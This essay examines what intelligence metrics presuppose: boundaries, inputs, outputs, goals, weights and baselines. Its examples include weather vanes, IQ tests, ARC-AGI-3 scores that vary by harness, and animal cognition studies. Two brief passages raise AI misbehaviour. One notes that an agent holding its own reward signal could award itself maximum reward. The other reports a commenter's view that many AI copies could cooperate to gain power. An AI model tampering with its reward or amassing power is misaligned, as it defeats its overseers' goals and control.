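# Measuring intelligence in animals, machines and other systems: the inputs, outputs and goals a metric presupposes

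## What an intelligence metric has to specify

An intelligence metric is a rule for scoring or ranking systems that is meant to reflect how intelligent they are. The IQ test is the most familiar example. Biologists have used other metrics to compare animals, and computer scientists have proposed some that would in principle put people, flies, robots and chess programs on a single scale. The mathematics varies widely, but someone must first decide what to count.

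A weather vane makes those decisions easy to see. Suppose we score how well a device points into the wind by taking the cosine of the angle between its pointer and the direction the wind is coming from, averaged over a month. The cosine is 1 when the pointer faces into the wind, 0 at a right angle and −1 when it faces downwind. A well-oiled vane scores very nearly 1, and a person with a wet finger would do worse, yet nobody calls the vane intelligent. The usual explanation, which seems right, is that the vane can do only one thing. But that explanation relies on a list of other things worth doing and some view of how much each of them matters, and the score included neither.

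### Five choices behind a score

Computing the vane's score requires first choosing a *system boundary*, the line between the thing under test and its surroundings. Here the boundary encloses the pointer, tail and spindle. If it also included a sailor who reads the vane, the combined system could steer a boat. Without the tail, the system could not turn into the wind.

The *sources* are the inputs, the variables on which the system's behaviour may depend during scoring. The vane's only relevant source is the push of the air on its tail. If it is sheltered from the air and given the wind's direction as a printed number, its score drops to chance. The *sinks* are the outputs, the variables through which the system's effects count. For the vane, the angle of the pointer counts, but the squeak of the spindle doesn't, even if the squeak is useful in some other way. Most of the literature calls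 these observations and actions, but "sources" and "sinks" also fit systems like the vane, which don't observe or act in the usual sense.

The metric must also specify a *goal*, which ranks or scores outcomes. The system may hold this goal itself, or the tester may impose it, as with the vane, which presumably holds none. Finally, the metric needs a *weighting*, which sets the relative importance of different goals and environments, and a *baseline*, the comparison performance from which the score counts upward.

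A toy case shows how much the goal and the weighting can affect a score. At one site, the wind comes from the west 80% of the time and from the east 20%. Three devices stand there, and the same cosine score applies to three goals.

| Device | Point into the wind | Point west | Point downwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vane | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Vane rusted in place, facing west | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
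| Vane spinning at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vanes rank in a different order under each goal, and the spinning vane ranks first under "point downwind". If the metric averages the first two goals with equal weight, the working vane and the rusted one tie at 0.8, so any small change in the weights decides which is "smarter". A vane's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. On the wind task, the working vane scores 1 point higher than random spinning but only 0.4 higher than the rusted vane.

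Some metrics include the baseline in the formula. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) divides the resources, such as steps, that a random walk uses to reach the solution by those the organism uses, and takes the base-10 logarithm as the organism's score. If the random walk takes 100,000 steps and the organism takes 1,000, the score is 2. If the baseline is instead a blind searcher that avoids places it has already visited, and that searcher needs 10,000 steps, the organism's score falls to 1, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

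*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives a similar list for a related question, whether a system is an agent at all. It makes the answer relative to four commitments: a boundary, a reference object such as a set of causal variables (for deciding whether the system is the source of its own action), a principle for telling whether the system is pursuing a goal, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as meaningful adaptation. The list has no weighting or baseline, probably because the paper treats agency as something a system has or lacks, whereas a metric has to give an amount. The paper also calls the commitments arbitrary, which may be too strong for metrics. A sailor has good reasons to score vanes on the wind task rather than on pointing west, but those reasons belong to the sailor and can't be discovered by inspecting the vane.

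### The loop between agent and environment

Formal work usually packs these choices into a loop. The version that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which has two parts: an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent answers with an action from a fixed, finite list. The environment responds with the next perception, and so on, which builds up a history:

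o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history. The *environment*, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history. Neither rule describes the mechanism behind it, so the policy could belong to an algorithm or to a person pressing buttons.

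Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". That policy may not be best with biased coins. If each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), so "two" becomes the better guess once p exceeds 2/3. A player that keeps count of the results and switches when the evidence favours it will do well with either sort of coin. A player that observed its winnings but not the coins would have less evidence and would tend to switch later.

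The agent is given rewards because a goal built into it would limit it to that goal, and instructions would require language. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason, since dogs mostly lack language. But rewards make the goal hard to see, because the environment μ determines when they arrive, so specifying μ also specifies the goal. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, and that they fold this system into the environment for convenience. The boundary between agent and environment must also leave the reward signal outside the agent. Otherwise, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, and the set-up would be meaningless.

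Even a fixed reward rule doesn't fully specify the goal, because rewards arrive over time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploring and earns 1.0 per round from then on. After 100 rounds, the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000, they are about 900 and 936. The second agent catches up at round 640, so it is the better agent only if the tester keeps counting after that.

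### Where the choices hide in the usual definitions

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. In most of these definitions, intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, relates to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter summarized these features in what became the most widely used informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

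That sentence states or implies all five choices. "Agent" presupposes a boundary. The sentence doesn't mention sources and sinks, but the agent needs them to connect to an environment. It refers to "goals" without listing them. "A wide range" leaves the weighting of environments open, though their formula later gives simpler environments more weight. "Measures" implies a scale, but the sentence doesn't define its zero.

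John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence more narrowly in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Strong legs and sharp eyes help an animal reach its goals, but they are not computation, so whoever measures intelligence this way has to subtract their contribution from the score. The definition also replaces the wide range of environments with a single one, "the world", so the weighting presumably follows whatever problems the world presents.

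Neither definition settles what a goal is. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 text by the reinforcement-learning researcher of that name, records this worry about McCarthy's wording and uses a thermostat as a test case. Sutton's answer, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. Whether the thermostat has a goal therefore depends partly on the observer, since a resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the house warm, while a repairer does best to think about its mechanism. A metric also has to specify which goal the system has. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for a team trying to throw the game. The strategy can also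 be smart under professional rules and foolish under college ones, so the metric has to specify the environment too.

Some definitions in the collection don't mention a goal. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". Legg and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking, and they treat reasoning, planning and learning as capacities that matter because of what they enable an agent to achieve. Definitions that do mention goals can still differ on whether efficiency matters. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version requires the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter's doesn't consider efficiency, so an enormous table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. The same table would do badly by Kurzweil's standard. Defining intelligence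 in terms of goals has spread well beyond AI. Hochberg (2023), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, wants a framework that covers physics, biology and machines, and he too starts from the ability to achieve goals.

### Why IQ seems to escape the problem

"Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests", wrote the psychologist Edwin Boring in 1923. This fairly describes how such tests work, since the test's author makes all five choices and the people who take it rarely notice them. The boundary runs around one person, without a phone or help from a neighbour. The sources are a booklet and an examiner's voice, and the sinks are marks on paper or spoken answers. The goal is to match the answer key, which rewards a preference for simple rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is 2k, but the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with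 58.

These choices cause little trouble among people because people are so alike. Most test-takers can see the page, hold the pencil and follow the instructions. People who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, so moderate changes in the weighting of the subtests should leave the ranking roughly unchanged. The choices matter more when test-takers are less alike. David Wechsler thought the older tests relied too heavily on verbal skill and so disadvantaged deaf people and people tested in a second language. He was objecting to the tests' sources and sinks, and he designed his own tests, which later became the standard, in response.

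IQ tests take their zero point from a population. Alfred Binet's test of 1905, the first of the modern type, compared each child with others of the same age. Early IQ scores were "mental age" divided by real age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old got 120. Modern scores fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. The formula is 100 + 15(x − m)/s, where x is the raw score and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the comparison group. A raw score of 40 becomes 130 in a group with mean 30 and standard deviation 5, but 107.5 in a group with mean 38 and standard deviation 4. When Terman brought Binet's test to America, he had to revise it because the French age norms did not fit American children well.

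Finally, an intelligence metric can be checked against something outside the test. Binet's scores predicted how well children did at school, which most people already accept as a sign of intelligence.

An octopus has no peers of its own age who have taken the same test, and nobody can explain the instructions to it. There is also no agreed outcome to check its score against. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. For programs, the peer group changes with every advance in technology, and some members may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. A tester also can't assume that a program's success on one task indicates success on the next. McCarthy gives the example of digit span, the length of a sequence of digits a child can repeat back. It correlates well with other intellectual abilities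 in children but is trivial for even a very limited computer. He expected a program's ability to score high on IQ tests to correlate only weakly with its usefulness.

In *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence*, Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences among humans "within the restricted range they occupy", but calls it completely irrelevant to AI. That is a bit too sweeping, since McCarthy thought that some IQ problems make useful challenges for programs, but Pinker is right that the IQ scale doesn't apply to AI. A metric can also do without a reference population. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines two such measures, capability and generality, based on how an agent's success varies with the difficulty of the task. The scale of difficulty partly replaces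 the norm group.

### Three claims about goals

Arguments about intelligence metrics tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One view is that an intelligence metric must specify some goal. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, argue that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. Gamez (2021) thinks that dependence on goals and rewards creates serious problems, and proposes measuring how accurately a system predicts. Other goal-free measures count the options open to a system. However, accurate prediction may itself be a goal rather than an alternative to one.

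The claim that a metric needs one *particular* goal, such as survival or usefulness to people, is much stronger than the claim that it needs some goal. Legg and Hutter accept only the weaker claim, since their definition covers many goals. Their remark about bacteria counts against survival as the only standard, at least for anyone who is sure that a crow is more intelligent than a bacterium. Someone committed to survival as the standard could instead accept that a bacterium may be as intelligent as a crow.

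The remaining claim, that the *ranking* depends on which goal the tester picks, doesn't follow from the need for a goal. If one system does at least as well as another on every goal under consideration, and better on some, then no positive weighting of those goals can reverse their order. In the vane example, without the goal "point downwind", the working vane and the rusted one both beat the spinning one under any weighting of the other two goals. Whether the working vane or the rusted one comes first depends entirely on the weights. If "point downwind" is included and given enough weight, the spinning vane comes first.

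## Where the system ends and what counts as its input and output

A laptop holds a learning program and a folder of 10,000 labelled bird photographs. A tester wants to know how well the laptop sorts pictures, and sets it ten tasks, such as telling two bird species apart or telling healthy X-rays from unhealthy ones. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. The tester must first decide whether the photographs are part of the system or part of its environment.

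If the training examples are part of the environment, the system is the learning program alone. It can learn any of the ten jobs if someone replaces the bird photographs with other examples, but it needs a lot of them. If training ended before the test and the environment contains no examples, the system is a finished bird model, which is excellent at birds but can't learn anything else. The tester can also split the data, so that the system has already learned from the bird photographs and the environment supplies some examples for each new job. Here are some invented accuracies, averaged over the ten jobs.

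| What the boundary encloses | No new examples | 100 per job | 10,000 per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program alone | 50% | 52% | 90% |
| Finished bird model | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Bird model that can go on learning | 54.5% | 80% | 90% |

On the same laptop, the finished model does better than the bare program when examples are scarce and much worse when they are plentiful. The bird model that can go on learning does at least as well as the others in every column, but that result depends on treating the bird photographs as part of the system. If the tester counts them as help, this model has used 11,000 photographs at 100 examples per job, while the bare program has used only 1,000.

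The boundary can also run through a program. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which a learning program processes its observations with a layered neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. With the narrower boundary, the early layers belong to the environment, and the agent observes the features they compute instead of the raw image. Jiang showed that even the best available policy can depend on which boundary the analyst picks.

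### The same model in two harnesses

For current AI models, the boundary question is mostly about the *harness*, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its outputs. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

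The harnesses differ in what information Astra keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra writes notes and carries forward only the ones it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation grows too long, this harness replaces the older material with a summary, a process called *compaction*. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much Astra reasons before it answers.

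| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score varies with the effort setting by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter score is 34 points above the best Standard score. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the Standard run that scored 62.7%, at $18,817 against $26,098.

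ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models, because every company's model is tested through the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter figure separately, to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. It plans to publish both figures from now on, with labels.

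OpenAI had objected to the official set-up in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to two features of the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but both runs used the same model and games, so the gain must come from the set-up. The published scores don't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, and neither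 do Astra's.

According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. This is a reasonable policy, but an identical interface can still put some models at a disadvantage, as right-handed scissors do to left-handed people. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing it may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. But if every company chooses its own harness, there is no obvious limit on what the harness may contain.

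The choice of harness also matters when comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In that respect, the Provider Adapter seems closer to their situation. The Standard harness is more like playing with severe amnesia and a notebook. So the Standard harness, though better for comparing two models, may be worse for comparing a model with a person.

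Comparing scores from different harnesses is wrong for either purpose. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the source of a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. TNW had repeated it in its own launch coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness Astra scores 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol, but a smaller one.

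A mixed comparison can reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), less than half of Astra's Standard score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% in that harness. Comparing that number with Astra's 62.7% would put Opus 5 far ahead. The 99.95% is a vendor's claim and may come from a different set of games, so it's weak evidence of how good Opus 5 is.

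A harness can also bring in knowledge that the model didn't work out itself. The software company Agno reports that the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the foundation's "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games after people built as much of their own intelligence into it as they could. These scores may be accurate, but they describe systems that include another model's notes or the insight of some ARC Prize staff.

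### What each system can sense

Astra's saved reasoning is an input that arrives with each request if the system is defined as only the trained model, and internal memory if the system also includes the harness. The score is the same either way, because the same text reaches the model. But the score does depend on whether the tester lets the model use that text at all, which is a choice about sources.

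In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez shows how hard it is to choose what counts as input when the systems have different senses. He imagines a robot, a dog and a person in one room. The robot is a basic Khepera, a small research machine with only ultrasonic distance sensors, so at best it can build a flat map of objects at its own height. The dog perceives the room in three dimensions, with limited colour and a detailed layout of smells. The person sees far more colour, smells less, and recognizes at a glance that a pattern on the wall is a map.

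To score a person, a dog and a Khepera robot on how well they predict what happens in a room, a tester needs a description of the room to check their predictions against. That description could be flat or three-dimensional, coloured or colourless, with or without smells. Physics describes the room in terms of elementary particles, but nobody can measure those completely. Gamez thinks it would be senseless to mark the person down for failing to predict smells, or the dog for failing to predict colours it can't see. He concludes that the only fair method is to compare each system's predictions with its own future internal states. For the Khepera, that means comparing the distance readings it predicts with the ones it gets.

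This removes an obvious unfairness, but a system's senses still affect its score, as Gamez accepts. The dog and the person can follow a ball bouncing around the room and predict its path. The ball appears in the Khepera's distance readings and vanishes without warning, so the robot will predict badly even if it makes the best possible use of those readings.

Gamez's way of counting situations has a similar effect. He treats two states of the environment as the same if the agent can't tell them apart, so a light that flashes red-green and a light that flashes green-red are one state for a colour-blind agent. His formula adds up accuracy over all the distinct states, so an agent with finer senses has more opportunities to score. If a tester averaged accuracy instead, a sensor sealed in a dark box could get a perfect score by always predicting "dark", unless the tester also corrected for difficulty.

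Whether the senses should count depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know which of the three would find a glove lost in the room, the dog's sense of smell should count and the test should leave the room as it is. If the tester wants to know how well each one uses the information it gets, the tester could try giving all three the same information, say by showing the person only the Khepera's distance readings. The person would probably do badly at first, but that wouldn't be a fair test of a human brain either, because human brains developed with input from eyes, much as OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning.

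### Strength, authority and intelligence

The choice of outputs raises a similar problem. Gamez describes two agents with the same goal, moving a heavy rock 50 metres, and the same plan for doing it, but only one is strong enough to carry out the plan. A metric based on rewards gives the stronger agent a higher score. Gamez calls this a mistake because the agents differ only in physical ability.

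The tester can fix this by choosing a different sink. If the tester scores the written plan and ignores the rock's position, the two agents tie. They would also tie if each could direct the same crane. But someone has to judge the written plans, and a plan is good partly because the planner can carry it out. A weak agent who thinks of putting logs under the rock has a better plan for its own body than a weak agent who decides to push harder. Gamez's case leaves this out by supposing that the plans are identical. In a real test, agents with different bodies would often need different plans, and the tester would have to decide how much credit an unexecuted plan deserves.

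The same issue came up in a dispute over whether intelligence is "the ability to achieve goals". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving roughly that definition in conversation and being asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate, and much less from strategic brilliance. His example of intelligence without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

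Patel's objection holds if the definition counts whatever goals people achieve from their actual positions, because a dictator's score then includes the work of his police and army. But Legg and Hutter's definition concerns success across a wide range of environments, and a government that obeys one particular man exists in very few of them. A tester applying this definition would put Stalin and Trevithick in the same office with the same army, then in the same workshop with the same tools. Stalin might well do better in the office, but he seems unlikely to invent the steam engine in the workshop. Scored this way, the goal-based definition doesn't just measure power, although it still counts political skill as a kind of intelligence, which Patel's alternative, skill with abstract concepts, doesn't.

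Hochberg's theory of intelligence also covers the army, as a "proxy". Hochberg uses this term for any support that wasn't part of a system at its start, including technology and society, and thinks that a general theory has to include proxies. This distinguishes the core system from its proxies but doesn't settle how much of a proxy's success to credit to the core system.

The system can also be a whole group. Patel points out that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to national outcomes, and that Britain's many inventors like Trevithick helped make it powerful even if Trevithick himself ended up poor. One commenter used the same idea against him, arguing that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI model could cooperate as one system, combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, and perhaps acquire the power that individual physicists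 lack. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, so the two partly agree. They disagree about how much power a sufficiently intelligent group would gain, a question that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

### Whether one boundary is correct

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalizes from cases like these, arguing that something is an agent only relative to a *frame*, the paper's word for the boundary and the three other commitments described earlier. It goes through four properties an agent needs and claims that each depends on a prior choice.

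To count as an agent, a system must be an individual, separate from its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, whether a person wielding a stick includes the stick depends on the activity. The system must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall isn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Which things count as sources depends on the variables in the causal model, so a system that is an agent under one set of variables may not be one under another. It must have goals, but any behaviour, even a rock's, is consistent with some goal. Finally, it must adapt. A fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

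An obvious objection to the part about boundaries is that moving the boundary picks out a different system, so the answer should change. A person with a stick and a person without one are two systems, and each can have a definite score. The paper's reply is that its case also rests on the other three properties. For metrics, though, I think the objection mostly succeeds, which is good news for measuring intelligence.

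Astra in the Standard harness and Astra in the Provider Adapter are two systems, each with its own score, so the scores don't contradict each other.

The step from the four properties to agency also has a gap. Agency requires all four, so a system that adapts under no acceptable frame isn't an agent under any of them, wherever the boundary is drawn. Showing that a system's agency depends on the frame requires finding one frame in which all four properties hold and another in which at least one fails. That seems easy for a thermostat, but for a rock it requires very generous standards for goals and adaptation, and the paper doesn't show that those standards are as good as stricter ones. The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition and proof for later. It also leaves open how to select a frame, though it suggests explanatory usefulness as one possible principle.

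A more ambitious proposal comes from Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, which agrees that intelligence is relative to a boundary but offers a rule for choosing one. Fagan models the agent and its environment as two physical systems that affect each other only through *ports*, which do the job of sources and sinks. He defines intelligence as

χ = W / I

where W is the goal-directed work that the agent causes in the environment, and I is the information it processes irreversibly, that is, by merging states so that nobody could recover which one came before. He measures I in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Merging states always has a minimum physical cost, so the formula rewards agents that get a lot done with little of this kind of processing.

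An admissible boundary must let the outside world influence the inside only through the ports, preserve the distinctions the agent needs for its task, and leave out parts that add processing but no useful work. Suppose a robot arm does 1,000 joules of useful work while irreversibly processing 500 nats, which gives 2 joules per nat. Including a camera that watches the street and processes another 500 nats lowers the score to 1 joule per nat, so the camera belongs outside. But if the goal includes keeping the arm away from passers-by, the camera may belong inside. The best boundary therefore depends on the goal, which Fagan says comes from outside the agent.

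Fagan's rule also gives each system the boundary that makes it score highest, and it may not identify a single boundary. The boundary must maximize both χ and a second ratio, the work supported per nat of information that the agent preserves, which Fagan calls consciousness in a strictly operational sense. If one boundary gives 3 and 1 on the two ratios and another gives 2 and 2, neither maximizes both.

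Measuring work in joules also fails to separate intelligence from strength. Suppose the strong agent pushes Gamez's rock 50 metres with a force of 500 newtons, which takes 25,000 joules, and both agents process 1,000 nats. The strong agent scores 25 joules per nat and the weak one scores 0. Large effects from small interventions also count, and Fagan's examples include a command that coordinates many machines. By that standard, a dictator who signs an order would score extremely high, so Patel's problem also arises when the measure uses physical units.

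### Could a rock compute anything?

The disputes so far concern a few plausible choices of boundary, input and output. Some philosophers have argued that testers have much more choice, because almost any object can count as computing almost anything under a suitable interpretation. If they are right, a tester could give a rock any score by choosing how to interpret it.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer with a limited number of states. A rusted weather vane can illustrate his method. Over five days the wind comes from the west, east, west, west and east, while the vane faces west throughout. The cosine of the angle between the vane and the wind averages 0.2. But the vane is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its temperature and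 its film of rust keep changing. Afterwards, someone writes a code book in which the vane's exact states on the second and fifth days mean "east" and its states on the other days mean "west". Under this code book, the vane matches the wind every day and scores 1.0.

John Searle gave the idea its best-known example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), suggesting that the molecules in the wall behind him contain some pattern of movement with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation could rule out the wall, but thought the deeper problem was that physical states count as symbols only because some observer treats them that way.

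David Chalmers replied to Putnam in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). His main point was that a computation involves both the states a system happens to pass through and what the system would have done from other states and with other inputs. The code book doesn't meet this second condition. If the wind had come from the west on the second day, a working vane would have turned, but the rusted vane would still have faced west, and the book would either have given "east" anyway or had no entry for the vane's slightly different state.

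Chalmers also found that requiring the right counterfactuals doesn't exclude enough systems. An object with a reliable clock and a part that can stay in any of many positions, like a dial, can meet that requirement for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required the computation's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate physical part, and the parts to affect one another in the right pattern. An ordinary rock almost certainly doesn't meet this added requirement for a word processor.

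Metrics that score a policy already provide some of this protection, because a policy also specifies outputs for histories that never occur. A tester can get much of the same protection by writing the code book before the trial and then varying the inputs. If the person reading the rusted vane looks at the wind and calls out its direction, however, the readings will be right in any wind and pass the counterfactual test, even though the vane contributes nothing. The tester can detect this by replacing the vane with a brick and checking whether the score falls. The same kind of swap would be useful for a harness that contains human insight or another model's notes.

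These constraints exclude the rock and the code book, but several serious candidates usually remain. Gamez acknowledges that his measure needs an observer to decide which physical states are inputs and which are predictions. A brain has neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves and blood flow, and a computer has program variables, memory chips and electromagnetic waves. Many of these respond to changed inputs in a regular way, so counterfactual tests don't narrow the candidates to one. He thinks it is impossible to search every level of description for the highest score, because there are effectively infinitely many levels. He suggests doing this search for small systems and otherwise accepting an estimate based on a reasonable choice of states. Causal tests can't settle which of Astra's harnesses to use either. In both, the model could have made a different move if the screen had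 shown a different board, so 62.7% and 99.9% both describe real abilities, and the tester still has to specify which system the score is about.

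## What animal testing shows about senses, bodies and motives

Psychologists began comparing the intelligence of animals after Darwin's theory suggested some continuity between animal and human minds. They have spent more than a century trying to apply intelligence metrics to animals with very different senses and bodies. Their central difficulty is that an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may be unable to see the difference between two cups, lack the fingers to open a lid, fear the experimenter, or not want the food.

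Some of these problems have simple fixes. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind and most females aren't, so a test with red and green cups would make the females look cleverer. Researchers avoid this by using blue and yellow objects, or black and white ones (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020, *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*). Motivation is harder to control. In the easiest condition of one memory test, marmosets could choose immediately, yet they did worse in it after a long series of harder trials than they had beforehand, probably because they had lost interest rather than the ability to do it.

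Results can also differ between groups of the same species. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes*, Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011) tested whether apes would add water to float a peanut within reach. None of the chimpanzees in the first group did, but 20% of those in another population did. A researcher who had tested only the first group might have concluded that chimpanzees can't solve the problem.

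An animal can also pass a test for the wrong reason, by using a source of information that the tester didn't know about. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, but he was reading small involuntary movements of the people watching him. Beran (2012) complains in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that researchers still submit studies in which the person who hides the food also watches the animal choose.

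### Bitterman's remedy and Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist M. E. Bitterman called the non-cognitive causes of success and failure *contextual variables*, and proposed dealing with them through *systematic variation*. If a fish fails a problem that rats solve for food, it may not be hungry enough, and researchers can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry. But they can test the fish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them, and rats succeed across a wide range, hunger is no longer a good explanation. The researchers then do the same for the size of the reward, the kind of response and so on.

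Bitterman (1965), in *The Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that animals from fish to monkeys differ in kind. Some of his later evidence came from experiments that suddenly reduced an animal's reward. When experimenters cut rats' reward for running down an alley from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats slowed down and ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming at the same speed. Bitterman concluded that the rats had expected the larger reward and that fish don't form expectations.

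*The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes findings that weaken the conclusion that goldfish don't form expectations of reward. Bitterman later found that goldfish learn which colours and line patterns go together, which is the kind of association that expectations were supposed to require. Rats also don't always slow down when a reward gets worse. They keep their speed when the experimenter replaces a strong sugar solution at the end of the alley with a weak one, and young rats react strongly to a cut in milk but hardly at all to a cut in food pellets. The goldfish may therefore have kept swimming steadily because of the kind of reward or the way the experimenters measured disappointment.

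Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found that contextual variables could explain every apparent difference in intellect between non-human species. He proposed that researchers should accept, until someone shows otherwise, that these species don't differ in intellect, either in which mechanisms they have or in how well those mechanisms work. He made an exception for humans, whose superiority he attributed to a specific capacity for acquiring language.

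This *null hypothesis* depends on what counts as intelligence. Macphail imagines two bird species that do equally well on every laboratory problem, but only one learns songs. He would call them equally intelligent, because he is interested in general problem-solving and song learning doesn't seem to contribute to it. This choice is defensible, but it gives song learning a weight of zero, and any positive weight would put the songbird ahead.

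The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. Macphail accepts only failures as evidence of a difference, since a chimpanzee's success doesn't show that an untested pigeon would fail. But any failure might have a contextual cause, and researchers can't rule out every possible one. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to Macphail, concedes that it may not be possible to show that he was wrong. Some researchers who don't require certainty recommend Bayesian statistics, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the same results and can separate evidence for equality from a lack of data. If a species fails under 20 sensible variations of a task, it might still succeed under another, but that becomes less likely.

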